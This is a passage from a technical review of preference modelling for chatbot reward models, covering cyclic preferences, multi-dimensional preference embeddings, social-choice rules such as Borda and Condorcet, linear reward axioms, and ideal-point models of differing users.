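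Allais's two choices, which no set of utilities can represent, fit SSB utility easily. Let φ be 1 for $5 million against $1 million, 11 for $1 million against nothing, and 13 for $5 million against nothing. Expected utility would require the last number to be 12. The certain million then beats the riskier gamble in choice 1 by 0.01 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01. In choice 2, the chance of $5 million beats the chance of $1 million by

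0.10 × 0.11 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.89 × 13 − 0.90 × 0.11 × 11 ≈ 0.08.

SSB utility still can't represent the user who prefers an even mix of Direct and Cautious to either one alone. The mix's score against Direct is half of φ(Cautious, Direct), and its score against Cautious is half of φ(Direct, Cautious). Each score is the negative of the other, so they can't both be positive.

Even when preferences between responses form a cycle, some mixture of the responses is unbeaten. In the cycle of Direct, Cautious and Referral, a chatbot that gives each a third of the time scores (0.69 − 0.69 + 0)/3 = 0 against any of them. A chatbot that mostly gives Cautious loses to one that gives Direct, so training on these scores pushes the mostly Cautious chatbot towards Direct, whereas training on equal Bradley-Terry scores would not.

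*A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) extends the theory to options whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world, by averaging φ over the states. If the states are prompts, this average can be used to compare whole chatbots, and *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trains on an average of this kind. But we can't tell from votes on single responses whether averaging is justified, for the same reason that we can't use them to test mixture independence.

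### What two dimensions exclude

Now suppose that Question beats all three responses in the cycle. The vectors for Direct, Cautious and Referral are equally long and evenly spaced, so they sum to zero. Question's score against a sum of vectors is the sum of its scores against each, so

*s*(Question, Direct) + *s*(Question, Cautious) + *s*(Question, Referral) = 0.

The three scores can't all be positive, wherever Question is placed. This also holds for cycles with unequal win rates, because the three vectors in any two-dimensional cycle surround the origin, so some positive weights make them sum to zero.

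A tournament records which option wins in each pair, with no ties. In *A Theory of Tournament Representations*, Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) show that two dimensions can represent a tournament if and only if it is locally transitive, meaning that for every option, the options it beats contain no cycle and neither do the options that beat it. With four options, this excludes only a cycle of three whose members all beat, or all lose to, the fourth.

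One direction of the proof follows from the picture, because the responses that a given response beats all lie within the same half-turn, where their angles put them in order. The other direction starts with a transitive order and reverses some of the vectors, which flips every comparison between a reversed vector and an unreversed one. For example, if Referral beats Cautious and Direct, and Cautious beats Direct, reversing the vector for Cautious produces the cycle above. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that every locally transitive tournament can be obtained from a transitive order in this way.

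If the preferences don't fit, the second free coordinate may not help at all. Suppose Question wins 80 per cent of its votes against each of the other three, and every pair has the same number of votes. The best two-dimensional fit gives Direct, Cautious and Referral the same vector, so it makes the same predictions as Bradley-Terry and has the same excess loss of 0.028 per comparison.

Four dimensions remove it. A construction in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one plane for the cycle and the other for Question's advantage. Adapted to these win rates, it gives the following vectors.

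| Response | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | (0.89, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Cautious | (−0.45, 0.77) | (0, 1) |
| Referral | (−0.45, −0.77) | (0, 1) |
| Question | (0, 0) | (1.39, 1) |

The Question response scores 0 against each of the others in the first plane and 1.39 in the second, which gives odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. The other three responses score 0 against one another in the second plane, so preferences among them depend only on the first.

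Huang and colleagues also argue that, for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle can't be represented together with a response that beats all its members. But their proof places the cycle's members in the same positions in every plane before adding the new response. It therefore shows only that a poor placement can rule out a dominant response, not that every placement does. The scores in their example need only one plane, so the others are free to represent the new response's wins.

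### Larger sets of responses

More complicated patterns need more dimensions. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that representing every tournament on *n* options takes at least on the order of √*n* dimensions, so no fixed number is enough for sets of every size. If a conjecture in their paper is true, the number needed grows in proportion to *n*.

Most real patterns are far simpler than the worst case. Ranking the options gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions a particular tournament needs. Two dimensions represent the ranking, and each option that beats one ranked above it adds at most two more. In the order Question, Direct, Cautious, Referral, only Referral beats an option above it, so the limit is four. Reversing vectors before ranking can lower the limit further.

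Rajkumar and colleagues checked 114 real tournaments from elections, sushi and car preferences, and other sources, with 5 to 23 options each. Of these, 76 were locally transitive and so needed only two dimensions. Among the other 38, those with up to nine options needed at most four or six dimensions.

Some of those extra dimensions may represent only noise. If coin tosses decided all six comparisons among four options, the result would violate local transitivity a quarter of the time. A developer who adds dimensions until the model matches every observed majority will therefore fit some majorities that arose by chance.

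### Results of the General Preference Model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its model on four sets of constructed cycles. The model predicted every preference in each set correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50 and 63 per cent. Bradley-Terry gives each response a single score, so it can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, or 67 per cent.

Each set had only 216 to 363 examples, and the cycles came from switching rating criteria between pairs rather than from human votes. The models trained for 50 epochs, and the test used different pairs from the same datasets. Every triple was a cycle, so a model that had seen two pairs from a triple could predict the third by always completing the cycle. The result therefore doesn't show that the embedding can tell cyclic triples from ordered ones.

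The paper also used RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model scores a better response above a worse one. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the embedding scored 91.90 and Bradley-Terry 90.56. The gain came from chat questions, and the embedding did slightly worse on safety and reasoning. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the embedding scored 82.29 and Bradley-Terry 74.85.

Much of the larger gain may have come from a weak baseline. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model, the Bradley-Terry model scored 79.76 with the smaller base, and the embedding's advantage fell from 7.4 points to 1.2.

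Their own model, Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC), adds an ordinary reward to the embedding:

*s*(*a*,*b*) = *r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) + cyclic score of *a* against *b*.

The reward can rank a dominant response above a cycle of any shape, which leaves the vectors free to represent the cycle. In a synthetic test with one dominant response and a cycle of three others, models first learned which response was dominant, raising their accuracy from 50 to 75 per cent. HRC then learned the cycle, but a two-dimensional General Preference Model did not, as expected from the geometry.

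Huang and colleagues also used RewardBench 2, where a model usually has to pick the best of four responses. The table gives the best result for each kind of model across the dimensions tested.

| Test | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B base, original paper | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| RewardBench, 8B base, original paper | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| RewardBench, 2B base, retrained | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
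| RewardBench, 8B base, retrained | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2B base | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8B base | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

On RewardBench 2, HRC beats the better of the other two models by 1.23 points with the smaller base and 0.85 with the larger. With both bases, HRC does better with two cyclic dimensions than with four.

### Cycles or extra capacity

These gains are weak evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because neither benchmark tests for cycles. RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, and RewardBench 2 tests whether it can separate good responses from bad ones. A model that gives each response a single score could get every item right, so the embeddings must be doing better for some other reason, such as easier training or a more flexible output.

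They can also fit transitive preferences that Bradley-Terry can't. One example is the earlier triple in which Question beats Cautious, Cautious beats Direct and Question beats Direct, all by 2 to 1. Vectors of length 0.895 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees reproduce these win rates exactly, because each pair is 60 or 120 degrees apart and those angles have the same sine. Bradley-Terry has an excess loss of about 0.006 per comparison on this triple. Xing's estimate of everything that single scores miss on Chatbot Arena was smaller, at about 0.0009.

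Small design choices matter about as much as the number of dimensions. With the 8B base, the eight-dimensional General Preference Model scored 91.90 on RewardBench. Without its prompt-dependent weights and fixed vector length, it scored 90.39, slightly below Bradley-Terry. Removing the fixed length from the larger HRC model raised its RewardBench 2 score from 70.67 to 71.25. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's lead on questions with several correct answers, where, with the larger base, it scored 74.51 to Bradley-Terry's 73.53. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the lead appears to come from a single question.

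HRC's cyclic part measures cycles alone only if the vectors average to zero, and in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Scoring each response against that average gives an ordinary ranking, which the cyclic part includes along with the cycles. A developer can subtract the average from every vector and add these scores to the reward. This leaves all predictions unchanged and makes the remaining part purely cyclic for that set of responses.

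Training chatbots on the embeddings has had mixed results. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model won more comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4, than chatbots trained with a Bradley-Terry model. But they wrote longer answers, and after the final round of training they did worse on length-corrected scores in all four settings. With the larger preference model and the paper's own training method, their answers averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry chatbots.

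*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from the same kind of embedding. Its chatbot won 56.5 per cent of comparisons after the length correction, against 41.9 per cent for one trained by a similar method on Bradley-Terry rewards. But the method also rescales each plane separately and reduces the weight of any plane that starts to dominate training. These changes could help even if no preference were cyclic, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from representing cycles.

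A model with more dimensions has more unknowns, so it generally needs more votes to estimate them equally well. For *K* responses, a single reward has *K* − 1 unknowns, and a model with a separate win rate for every pair has *K*(*K* − 1)/2. The number for a low-dimensional embedding is between these two.

### Choosing the dimension with held-out triples

Umer and colleagues argue that the best number of planes depends on the training data rather than on the model, and they use three for theirs. A developer can estimate this number by setting aside some prompts before training, gathering a set of responses to each, and collecting repeated votes on every pair in the set. Three responses per prompt are enough to check whether the model predicts cycles, but four are better for choosing the number of planes, because preferences among any three responses fit in a single plane.

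The developer then trains a single-score model and embedding models with 2, 4, 6 and 8 dimensions, using the same encoder, data and amount of tuning for each. Each model should be trained several times from different random starts, because the differences reported so far are small enough that chance could affect them. A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest model whose loss on the held-out votes is within one standard error of the lowest. The standard error should be calculated from the variation between prompts, because the model's errors on votes for the same prompt are correlated.

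Extra dimensions can lower the average loss without representing cycles. To check whether they represent cycles, the developer can split the held-out votes in half, use one half to sort the triples into cyclic and ordered ones, and measure the loss on the other half. Using the same votes for both steps would count cycles that arose by chance as real ones. If the gain comes mainly from the cyclic triples, the extra dimensions are representing cycles. If it is just as large on the ordered triples, the embedding is either correcting win rates that violate the product rule or training better.

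It also helps to count how often the model gets all three majorities in a triple right. A model that gives each option a single score never does this when the majorities form a cycle. A model that predicts a cycle for every triple and picks its direction at random gets half the cycles right on average, but it gets every ordered triple wrong, so the developer has to check both cyclic and ordered triples.

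Rare cycles are easy to miss if the developer looks only at the average loss. If one triple in twenty is a cycle with odds of 2 to 1 on each pair, and a single score fits the rest, even a perfect model's average loss is only 0.003 lower than the single score's. Detecting that improvement 80 per cent of the time takes about 4,200 held-out votes. If the embedding does no better than the single score on a much smaller test, the developer can keep the single score because it is simpler, but can't conclude that the preferences contain no cycles.

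## Fitting one score to many people

Developers usually train a reward model on votes pooled from many annotators. The pooled votes can violate axioms even when each annotator's own votes satisfy them. Suppose three users rank the medicine responses as follows.

| User | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Direct | Cautious | Referral |
| B | Cautious | Referral | Direct |
| C | Referral | Direct | Cautious |

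Each user's preferences are complete and transitive, so a separate score for each user can represent them exactly. But A and C prefer Direct to Cautious, A and B prefer Cautious to Referral, and B and C prefer Referral to Direct. These majorities form a cycle, known as a Condorcet cycle. The odds are two to one, as in the cycle from earlier sections, and the best Bradley-Terry fit again gives all three responses the same score.

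Such a cycle can't happen if one of the three responses is nobody's last choice. Suppose nobody ranks Cautious last. Anyone who prefers Direct to Cautious must then prefer Cautious to Referral, and therefore Direct to Referral. So if a majority prefers Direct to Cautious, a majority also prefers Direct to Referral, which breaks the cycle. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction. Preferences that are single-peaked along a shared line, such as length, meet this condition for any three responses. The preferences in the table above don't meet it, because each response is somebody's last choice.

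### What the pooled fit computes

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof that the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate when every pair gets the same number of votes. Let *f*(*t*) be the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for a response with score *t* against all the responses in the set. Raising *t* raises every predicted win rate, so *f* is strictly increasing. If *r*(*y*) is the fitted score of response *y*, then *f*(*r*(*y*)) equals the actual average win rate of *y*, counting a response against itself as half a win. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

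In voting theory this is the Borda rule, which ranks candidates by the votes they win across all pairs. It can overrule a majority, as it does when 51 people rank Direct first, Cautious second and Referral third, and 49 rank Cautious first, Referral second and Direct third.

| Response | Votes won, out of 200 | Majorities won, out of 2 | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51 + 51 = 102 | 2 | 0 |
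| Cautious | 49 + 100 = 149 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Referral | 49 + 0 = 49 | 0 | −0.80 |

Direct wins both of its majority votes, which makes it the Condorcet winner, but Cautious gets the highest score. The model predicts that Cautious beats Direct 67 per cent of the time, but Cautious wins only 49 per cent. As in the earlier example adapted from Xing, the majority preferences are transitive, but the trained scores don't match their order.

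The favourite of a larger majority can lose too. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), blue is the favourite colour of three people out of five, but red wins under the Borda rule by 7 points to 6. The same can happen with *n* responses when one group ranks Direct first and Cautious second, and everyone else ranks Cautious first and Direct last. Direct then gets the top score only if the first group makes up more than a share 1 − 1/*n* of the people. With ten responses, Direct could be the favourite of 89 per cent of people and still come second.

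The outcome also depends on which other responses annotators saw. Without Referral, Direct would beat Cautious by 51 to 49 and get the higher score. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that this kind of problem is hard to avoid. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power, and rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options.

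Whether the Borda order is a mistake depends on what the developer wanted to preserve. Everyone ranks Cautious first or second, while 49 people rank Direct last, so Cautious may well be the better compromise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes the usual criticism that the rule favours bland options over ones that some people love and others dislike. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) partly defends the rule by proving that RLHF can produce a model almost as useful on average as the best possible one, provided that the compared responses come from the same distribution as the model's outputs before RLHF. When the distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it is fairly small unless they differ greatly.

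A developer can also train directly on the pairwise win rates, without fitting a score. One such method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. For the groups of 51 and 49 people, that policy always gives Direct, which nearly half of them rank last. For the three users with rotated orders, it gives each response a third of the time.

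### How common Condorcet cycles are

A reward can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, without ties, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough. Three responses can be ranked in six orders, and about 6 per cent of the ways to divide a population among those orders produce a cycle.

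With many responses, cycles become almost certain under the paper's assumptions. It supposes that at least three annotators each draw a ranking of *n* responses at random. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely. In the more general version, the Luce model, an annotator picks a favourite in proportion to the responses' weights, as under Luce's choice axiom, then fills the remaining places in the same way. If the weights stay within fixed limits, then

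P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − *c*₁e^(−*c*₂*n*),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

This result depends heavily on the random rankings. Under the Luce model, the population's win rates follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a single score represents the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear only because a small panel's majorities can differ from the population's. For example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 for Question, Cautious and Direct reproduce the win rates in the first table of this report. Three annotators drawn from that population have cyclic majorities 2.5 per cent of the time, and the figure falls towards zero as the panel grows.

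If all rankings are equally likely, the population is evenly split on every pair, so chance alone decides which response most annotators prefer. With three annotators, one triple of responses in 18 forms a cycle on average, or about 6.7 of the 120 triples among ten responses.

The theorem also counts a single cycle as a failure. If ten responses contain only one cyclic triple, a score can still match 44 of the 45 majorities. Because the weights stay within fixed limits, responses get closer in quality as more are added, so many of the cycles involve responses that the population finds almost equally good. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect any score to match every majority of a small panel, but it doesn't show that the mismatches are large or that the wider population has cyclic preferences.

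### Training with one vote per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the same five researchers (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also ask why reward training works well in practice if the Borda rule can overrule majorities. They point out that usually only one person labels each comparison, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. If annotators compare every pair in a set once, a response's total votes equal the number of rivals it beats. A response that beats all its rivals then has the most votes, and Bradley-Terry training gives it the highest score. If all the labels fit a single ranking, training recovers that ranking.

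This is correct, but training recovers the order of the collected labels, which may differ from the order of the population's majorities. Suppose the developer draws a separate annotator for each pair from the 51 and 49 people above. Direct wins both of its comparisons only 26 per cent of the time, and cautious wins both of its own 49 per cent of the time. In the remaining 25 per cent, the three labels form a cycle. A reward model also shares its encoder across thousands of prompts. If many of those prompts are similar, training averages their labels, which restores the Borda order.

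The guarantee also applies only when the labels contain a winner or a consistent order. If annotators tossed coins, the chance that one response beat all the others would be 50 per cent in a set of four, but less than 4 per cent in a set of nine. Even when the labels are consistent, the size of the score gaps means nothing, because widening a gap always improves the fit to a win rate of 0 or 1.

Xiao and colleagues suggest a remedy for data with several votes per pair. The developer replaces the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice, then trains as usual. The resulting scores rank responses by how many majorities they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the example, this puts Direct first, Cautious second and Referral third. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that many prominent systems already take majority labels, usually because their developers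 regard the minority votes as noise. The drawback is that Direct's 51 to 49 win over Cautious counts as much as Cautious's 100 to 0 win over Referral.

### When a linear reward reverses a unanimous preference

So far, we have assumed that each response can have any score. Many reward models keep the encoder's features fixed and learn only a weight for each, which limits the orders they can produce. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give the example of three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. Weighting that feature can produce only two of the six possible orders. As with the user who liked medium-length answers, neither order puts the middle response first, so the model must contradict even a unanimous preference for it.

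A linear reward can contradict a unanimous preference even when different weights would respect it. Suppose the features are plainness and caution. Seventy per cent of users give plainness a weight of 3 and caution a weight of −1, and the other 30 per cent give plainness −1 and caution 3. The training set has 41 prompts, each with one pair of responses, and every pair receives the same number of votes.

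| How the first response differs from the second | Users who prefer the first | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 more units of plainness | 70% | 20 |
| 1 more unit of caution | 30% | 20 |
| 1 more unit of each | 100% | 1 |

The best Bradley-Terry fit gives plainness a weight of 0.46 and caution a weight of −0.72, so on the last prompt the first response scores 0.26 lower than the second, although every user prefers the first. The votes on plainness and caution are equally lopsided, but the responses compared on caution differ by only one unit, so caution needs a larger weight to match the votes. The last prompt alone has too little influence on the fit to correct this.

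The imbalance between prompts matters in this example, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same failure can occur when annotators judge every pair equally often. The theorem covers Bradley-Terry and other convex losses, and assumes that each annotator's preferences fit a weighted sum. The paper also proves that majority labels can't fully solve the problem, because any method that produces a linear reward from only the direction of each majority will sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

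*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats each "voter" as a principle for comparing responses, such as helpfulness or low toxicity. Reversing a unanimous preference then means giving the higher reward to a response that is worse on every principle. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the problem persists when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree instead of a weighted sum, though sufficiently even coverage of the feature space prevents these reversals.

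Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far preferences are from fitting the features by adding a correction ε for each response:

*r*(*y*) = θ · φ(*y*) + ε(*y*).

They look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward agree with every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible. Where majority preferences form a cycle, their method drops enough of them to break the cycle, but never drops a unanimous preference. The corrections can't be used to score new responses, so a second version of the method also penalises the pairs that the weighted sum θ · φ(*y*) ranks wrongly without corrections.

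They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing a political question. Five people ranked four statements on each question. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 17.5 per cent of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 1.4 per cent for the second version of their method. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 2.2 and 0.4 per cent. These errors were measured on the same rankings used for fitting, with 768 weights for 2,000 statements. They therefore show that the features can represent most of the majority preferences, but not that the new method would predict preferences better for new statements. Part of the difference arises because their method is designed to match majorities, while Bradley-Terry is designed to match all the votes.

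### How a coarse encoder hides disagreement

Adding features lets a reward model represent more orderings, but it can also reveal disagreements that a coarser encoder hid. Dong and colleagues study this by splitting the excess loss into the two parts described earlier. Let *p* be annotators' actual win rate for a pair, and let *p̃* be the average of *p* over all pairs that look the same to the encoder. The embedding loss is the extra loss from predicting *p̃* instead of *p*. The agreement cost is the further loss from replacing *p̃* with a win rate that a single score can produce.

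In the cycle of Direct, Cautious and Referral, if the encoder records only whether a response is short, the whole excess loss of 0.057 per comparison is embedding loss. The short responses are Direct, which beats Cautious two times in three, and Referral, which beats it one time in three, so on average short responses beat long ones half the time. Equal scores fit this average exactly, so the agreement part of the excess loss is zero, even though annotators disagree as much as before.

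Dong and colleagues prove a lower limit on the total:

excess loss ≥ 2*e* + ½ℓ²*P*.

Here *e* is the average squared difference between *p* and *p̃*. *P* is the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in the win rates *p̃*, with each majority at least ½ + δ. The developer chooses δ to set how strong a cycle must be to count. Each cycle counts in proportion to *p̃*(1 − *p̃*) for its most lopsided pair. ℓ is the log-odds of a win rate of ½ + δ. For the three medicine responses with an encoder that separates them all, *e* is 0, ℓ is 0.69 and *P* is 0.049, so the limit is 0.012. The limit is valid but loose, since the actual excess loss is 0.038. Both figures include draws that compare a response with itself.

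Replacing a coarser encoder with a richer one that keeps all its distinctions can't increase *e*. Dong and colleagues also prove a lower limit on *P* that the same change can't decrease. They conclude that there is a trade-off, and that both very small and very large embeddings can be worse than one in between.

That conclusion doesn't hold for the best possible reward. The head of a richer model can give the same scores as before without using the new distinctions, so the lowest achievable total loss never rises. Refining the encoder moves loss from the embedding loss to the agreement cost, and may reduce the total. If the lower limit on the agreement cost rises, the embedding loss falls by at least as much.

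They ran experiments on ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They turned the items into vectors with a pretrained sentence encoder. At each dimension, they grouped items that looked the same and fitted one score to each group. As the dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose on all three datasets. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

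The theory doesn't explain this last result. The fitting procedure may have stopped before reaching the best scores, or the groups at a higher dimension may not have preserved all the distinctions made at a lower one. For DPO, Dong and colleagues kept the chatbot fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, so coarser groups could smooth out errors that retraining would have corrected. The losses were calculated on the full datasets rather than on held-out votes, so they don't show that richer models fit noise and do worse on new votes, which would be a good reason to prefer a smaller model.

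Training the encoder and the reward together doesn't reliably find a good balance either. In a simulation on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues repeatedly fitted a reward and shifted the set of responses towards those with high scores, and the total excess loss rose over ten rounds. They also prove that this process can settle only when every remaining response has the same reward. A good outcome can meet this condition too, such as when only the best response remains.

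A low agreement cost isn't a good reason to choose an encoder, because an encoder that gives every response the same vector has no agreement cost. A fairer comparison uses the total loss on held-out votes, measured against a model with a separate win rate for every pair of actual responses.

### What pooled votes reveal about disagreement

Pooled votes can't show why people disagree. Saravanan and colleagues work out exactly how much anonymous forced choices leave undetermined. Suppose a share *p* of votes favours one response, and let μ = 2*p* − 1. The share of answers from people with no preference, α, could be anything from 0 to 1 − |μ|. Given α, persistent disagreement between people, τ, could be anything from 0 to 1 − α − μ².

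When votes split two to one, μ is 1/3, so up to two thirds of the answers could be arbitrary, and persistent disagreement could be anywhere from 0 to 0.89. Three very different pools could produce the same cycle of two-to-one majorities.

| Pool | Persistent disagreement | Share with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal groups with firm, rotated orders | 0.89 | 0 |
| Identical people who waver, choosing the majority's response two times in three | 0 | 0 |
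| On each pair, a third firmly prefer the majority's response and the rest toss a coin | 0.22 | 0.67 |

A separate score for each group would help with the first pool. No grouping of people would help with the second, because everyone in it has the same cyclic tendencies. For the third, the chatbot could ask users what they need, or the developer could find out why annotators can't choose.

A few repeated questions can separate the first two pools. People with firm preferences always give the same answer twice. Those who waver two to one repeat their answer 56 per cent of the time (⅔² + ⅓²), so the chance that six of them all repeat their answers is about 3 per cent. An option to abstain identifies the third pool, because two thirds of its answers would be abstentions.

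But repeats and abstentions on separate pairs still can't show whether each person's preferences are transitive. Suppose two thirds of people firmly prefer Direct to Cautious, Cautious to Referral and Referral to Direct, and the remaining third firmly hold the reverse cycle. On every pair, their votes would split the same way as those of the three groups with rotated orders. They would also give the same answers when asked again, and nobody would abstain. A separate score for each group would represent the rotated orders perfectly, but no score could represent anyone in the cyclic pool. To tell the two pools apart, the developer has to ask the same person about all three pairs.

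## Representing differences between people with a few dimensions

No single score can represent three users whose rankings of Direct, Cautious and Referral are rotations of one another. But a developer can't train a separate reward model for each of a million users, most of whom have cast only a few votes. Developers usually compromise by giving each user a few coordinates of their own and sharing the rest of the model across users.

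One way to do this is a reward basis, a small set of shared reward functions φ₁ to φₖ that each person weights differently. A person with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ has the reward

*r*(*x*,*y*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*,*y*) + … + *w*ₖφₖ(*x*,*y*).

The other is an ideal-point model, which places people and responses in the same space. A person at point *u* prefers response *a* to response *b* exactly when *a* is nearer:

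‖*a* − *u*‖ < ‖*b* − *u*‖.

### A user who wants moderate caution

Suppose the four medicine responses have caution levels of 0 for Direct, 1 for Question, 3 for Cautious and 7 for Referral, and a user's ideal level is 3.2. The ideal-point model ranks the responses by their distance from 3.2, which puts Cautious first, followed by Question, Direct and Referral. A reward basis whose only function is caution can't produce this ranking, because it must put either Referral or Direct first.

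Adding the square of caution as another reward function solves the problem, for the same reason as in the earlier example about length. With *d* coordinates,

−‖*a* − *u*‖² = −‖*a*‖² + 2*u*·*a* − ‖*u*‖²,

and the last term cancels in any comparison. An ideal-point model with *d* coordinates is therefore a reward basis with *d* + 1 functions, in which everyone gives the same weight to −‖*a*‖². Conversely, an ideal point very far out in one direction ranks any finite set of responses almost exactly as a weighted sum would, so ideal points can also represent a user who always wants more caution.

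A reward basis with both caution and squared caution can represent some users that an ideal point on the line can't, such as a user who wants either a plain answer or a firm referral but nothing in between. That user gives squared caution a positive weight, whereas the ideal-point model makes it negative for everyone.

### How many rankings fit

The psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced the ideal-point model in 1950 under the name "unfolding". Folding a line of options at a person's ideal point puts the options in that person's order of preference.

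With the responses fixed on a line, a person's ranking changes only when their ideal point crosses the midpoint between two responses. There are *m*(*m* − 1)/2 midpoints for *m* responses, so at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 rankings are possible. For the four medicine responses, at most 7 of the 24 rankings can occur.

| Ideal level of caution | Ranking |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | Direct, Question, Cautious, Referral |
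| 0.5 to 1.5 | Question, Direct, Cautious, Referral |
| 1.5 to 2 | Question, Cautious, Direct, Referral |
| 2 to 3.5 | Cautious, Question, Direct, Referral |
| 3.5 to 4 | Cautious, Question, Referral, Direct |
| 4 to 5 | Cautious, Referral, Question, Direct |
| above 5 | Referral, Cautious, Question, Direct |

Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a fit. Suppose one user has the ranking in the fourth row and another ranks Question first, then Cautious, Referral and Direct. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line. But the fourth-row user must lie above the midpoint of Question and Cautious and below the midpoint of Direct and Referral, so the first midpoint must be lower than the second. The other user must lie below the first midpoint and above the second, which requires the opposite, so no spacing of the responses in this order fits both users.

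Ideal points on a line always give single-peaked preferences, which rule out majority cycles. Kamiya, Orlik and colleagues (2004) explain in *Ranking Patterns of the Unfolding Model and Arrangements* that when an odd number of people have ideal points on a line, the majority's preferences match those of the person with the median ideal point.

More coordinates allow more rankings. Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues (2026), in *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences*, cite a general formula for the maximum. One way to calculate it is to multiply out

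(1 + *t*)(1 + 2*t*)…(1 + (*m* − 1)*t*)

and add the coefficients up to *t*^*d*. For four responses the product is 1 + 6*t* + 11*t*² + 6*t*³, which gives 7 rankings for one coordinate, 18 for two and all 24 for three.

| Coordinates | Rankings of 4 responses, out of 24 | Rankings of 10 responses, out of 3,628,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 46 |
| 2 | 18 | 916 |
| 3 | 24 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 24 | 342,964 |
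| 9 | 24 | 3,628,800 |

A reward basis with the same number of coordinates is more restrictive. One reward function allows only two rankings, one the reverse of the other. With two functions, rotating the weights through a full circle swaps the order of each pair of responses twice, so *m* responses can have at most *m*(*m* − 1) rankings, or 12 for four responses.

### How many dimensions any set of rankings needs

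These counts assume that the responses' positions are fixed. Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, asked how many dimensions are enough if we can also choose those positions. When rankings may include ties, *d* dimensions can represent every possible set of rankings of *A* responses by *I* people if and only if *d* is at least the smaller of *I* and *A* − 1. The paper's abstract has "d=min(I,A-1)", but a larger *d* also works because the extra dimensions can go unused.

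Without ties, one dimension fewer is sometimes enough. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) gives the threshold for *I* people and *A* responses as either the smaller of *I* − 1 and *A* − 1 or the smaller of *I* and *A* − 1, depending on *I* and *A*. For example, *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences* (Bulteau, 2022) reports that a plane can represent any three people's strict rankings of up to seven responses, but Bogomolnaia and Laslier found three rankings of eight responses that it can't.

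Either *A* − 1 or *I* dimensions are enough for strict rankings. With *A* − 1 dimensions, one can put the responses at the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and for any ranking there is then a point whose distances to the corners follow that order. With *I* dimensions, one can give each person an axis, place the responses along it in that person's order, and put the person's ideal point far out at the preferred end. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove that the same number is enough for a family of other distance measures, including the sum of the differences on each coordinate.

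According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), *n* people whose rankings of *n* responses are rotations of one another can't be represented in *n* − 2 dimensions. The three users with the Condorcet cycle therefore need two dimensions, and ten users with rotated rankings of ten responses need nine.

Such cases are common if people rank responses at random. If 20 people rank three responses at random, a formula from Thorburn and colleagues gives at least a 92 per cent chance that their rankings include three rotated rankings, which cannot all be represented on a line. With many people and many responses, almost no random set of rankings fits in a few dimensions.

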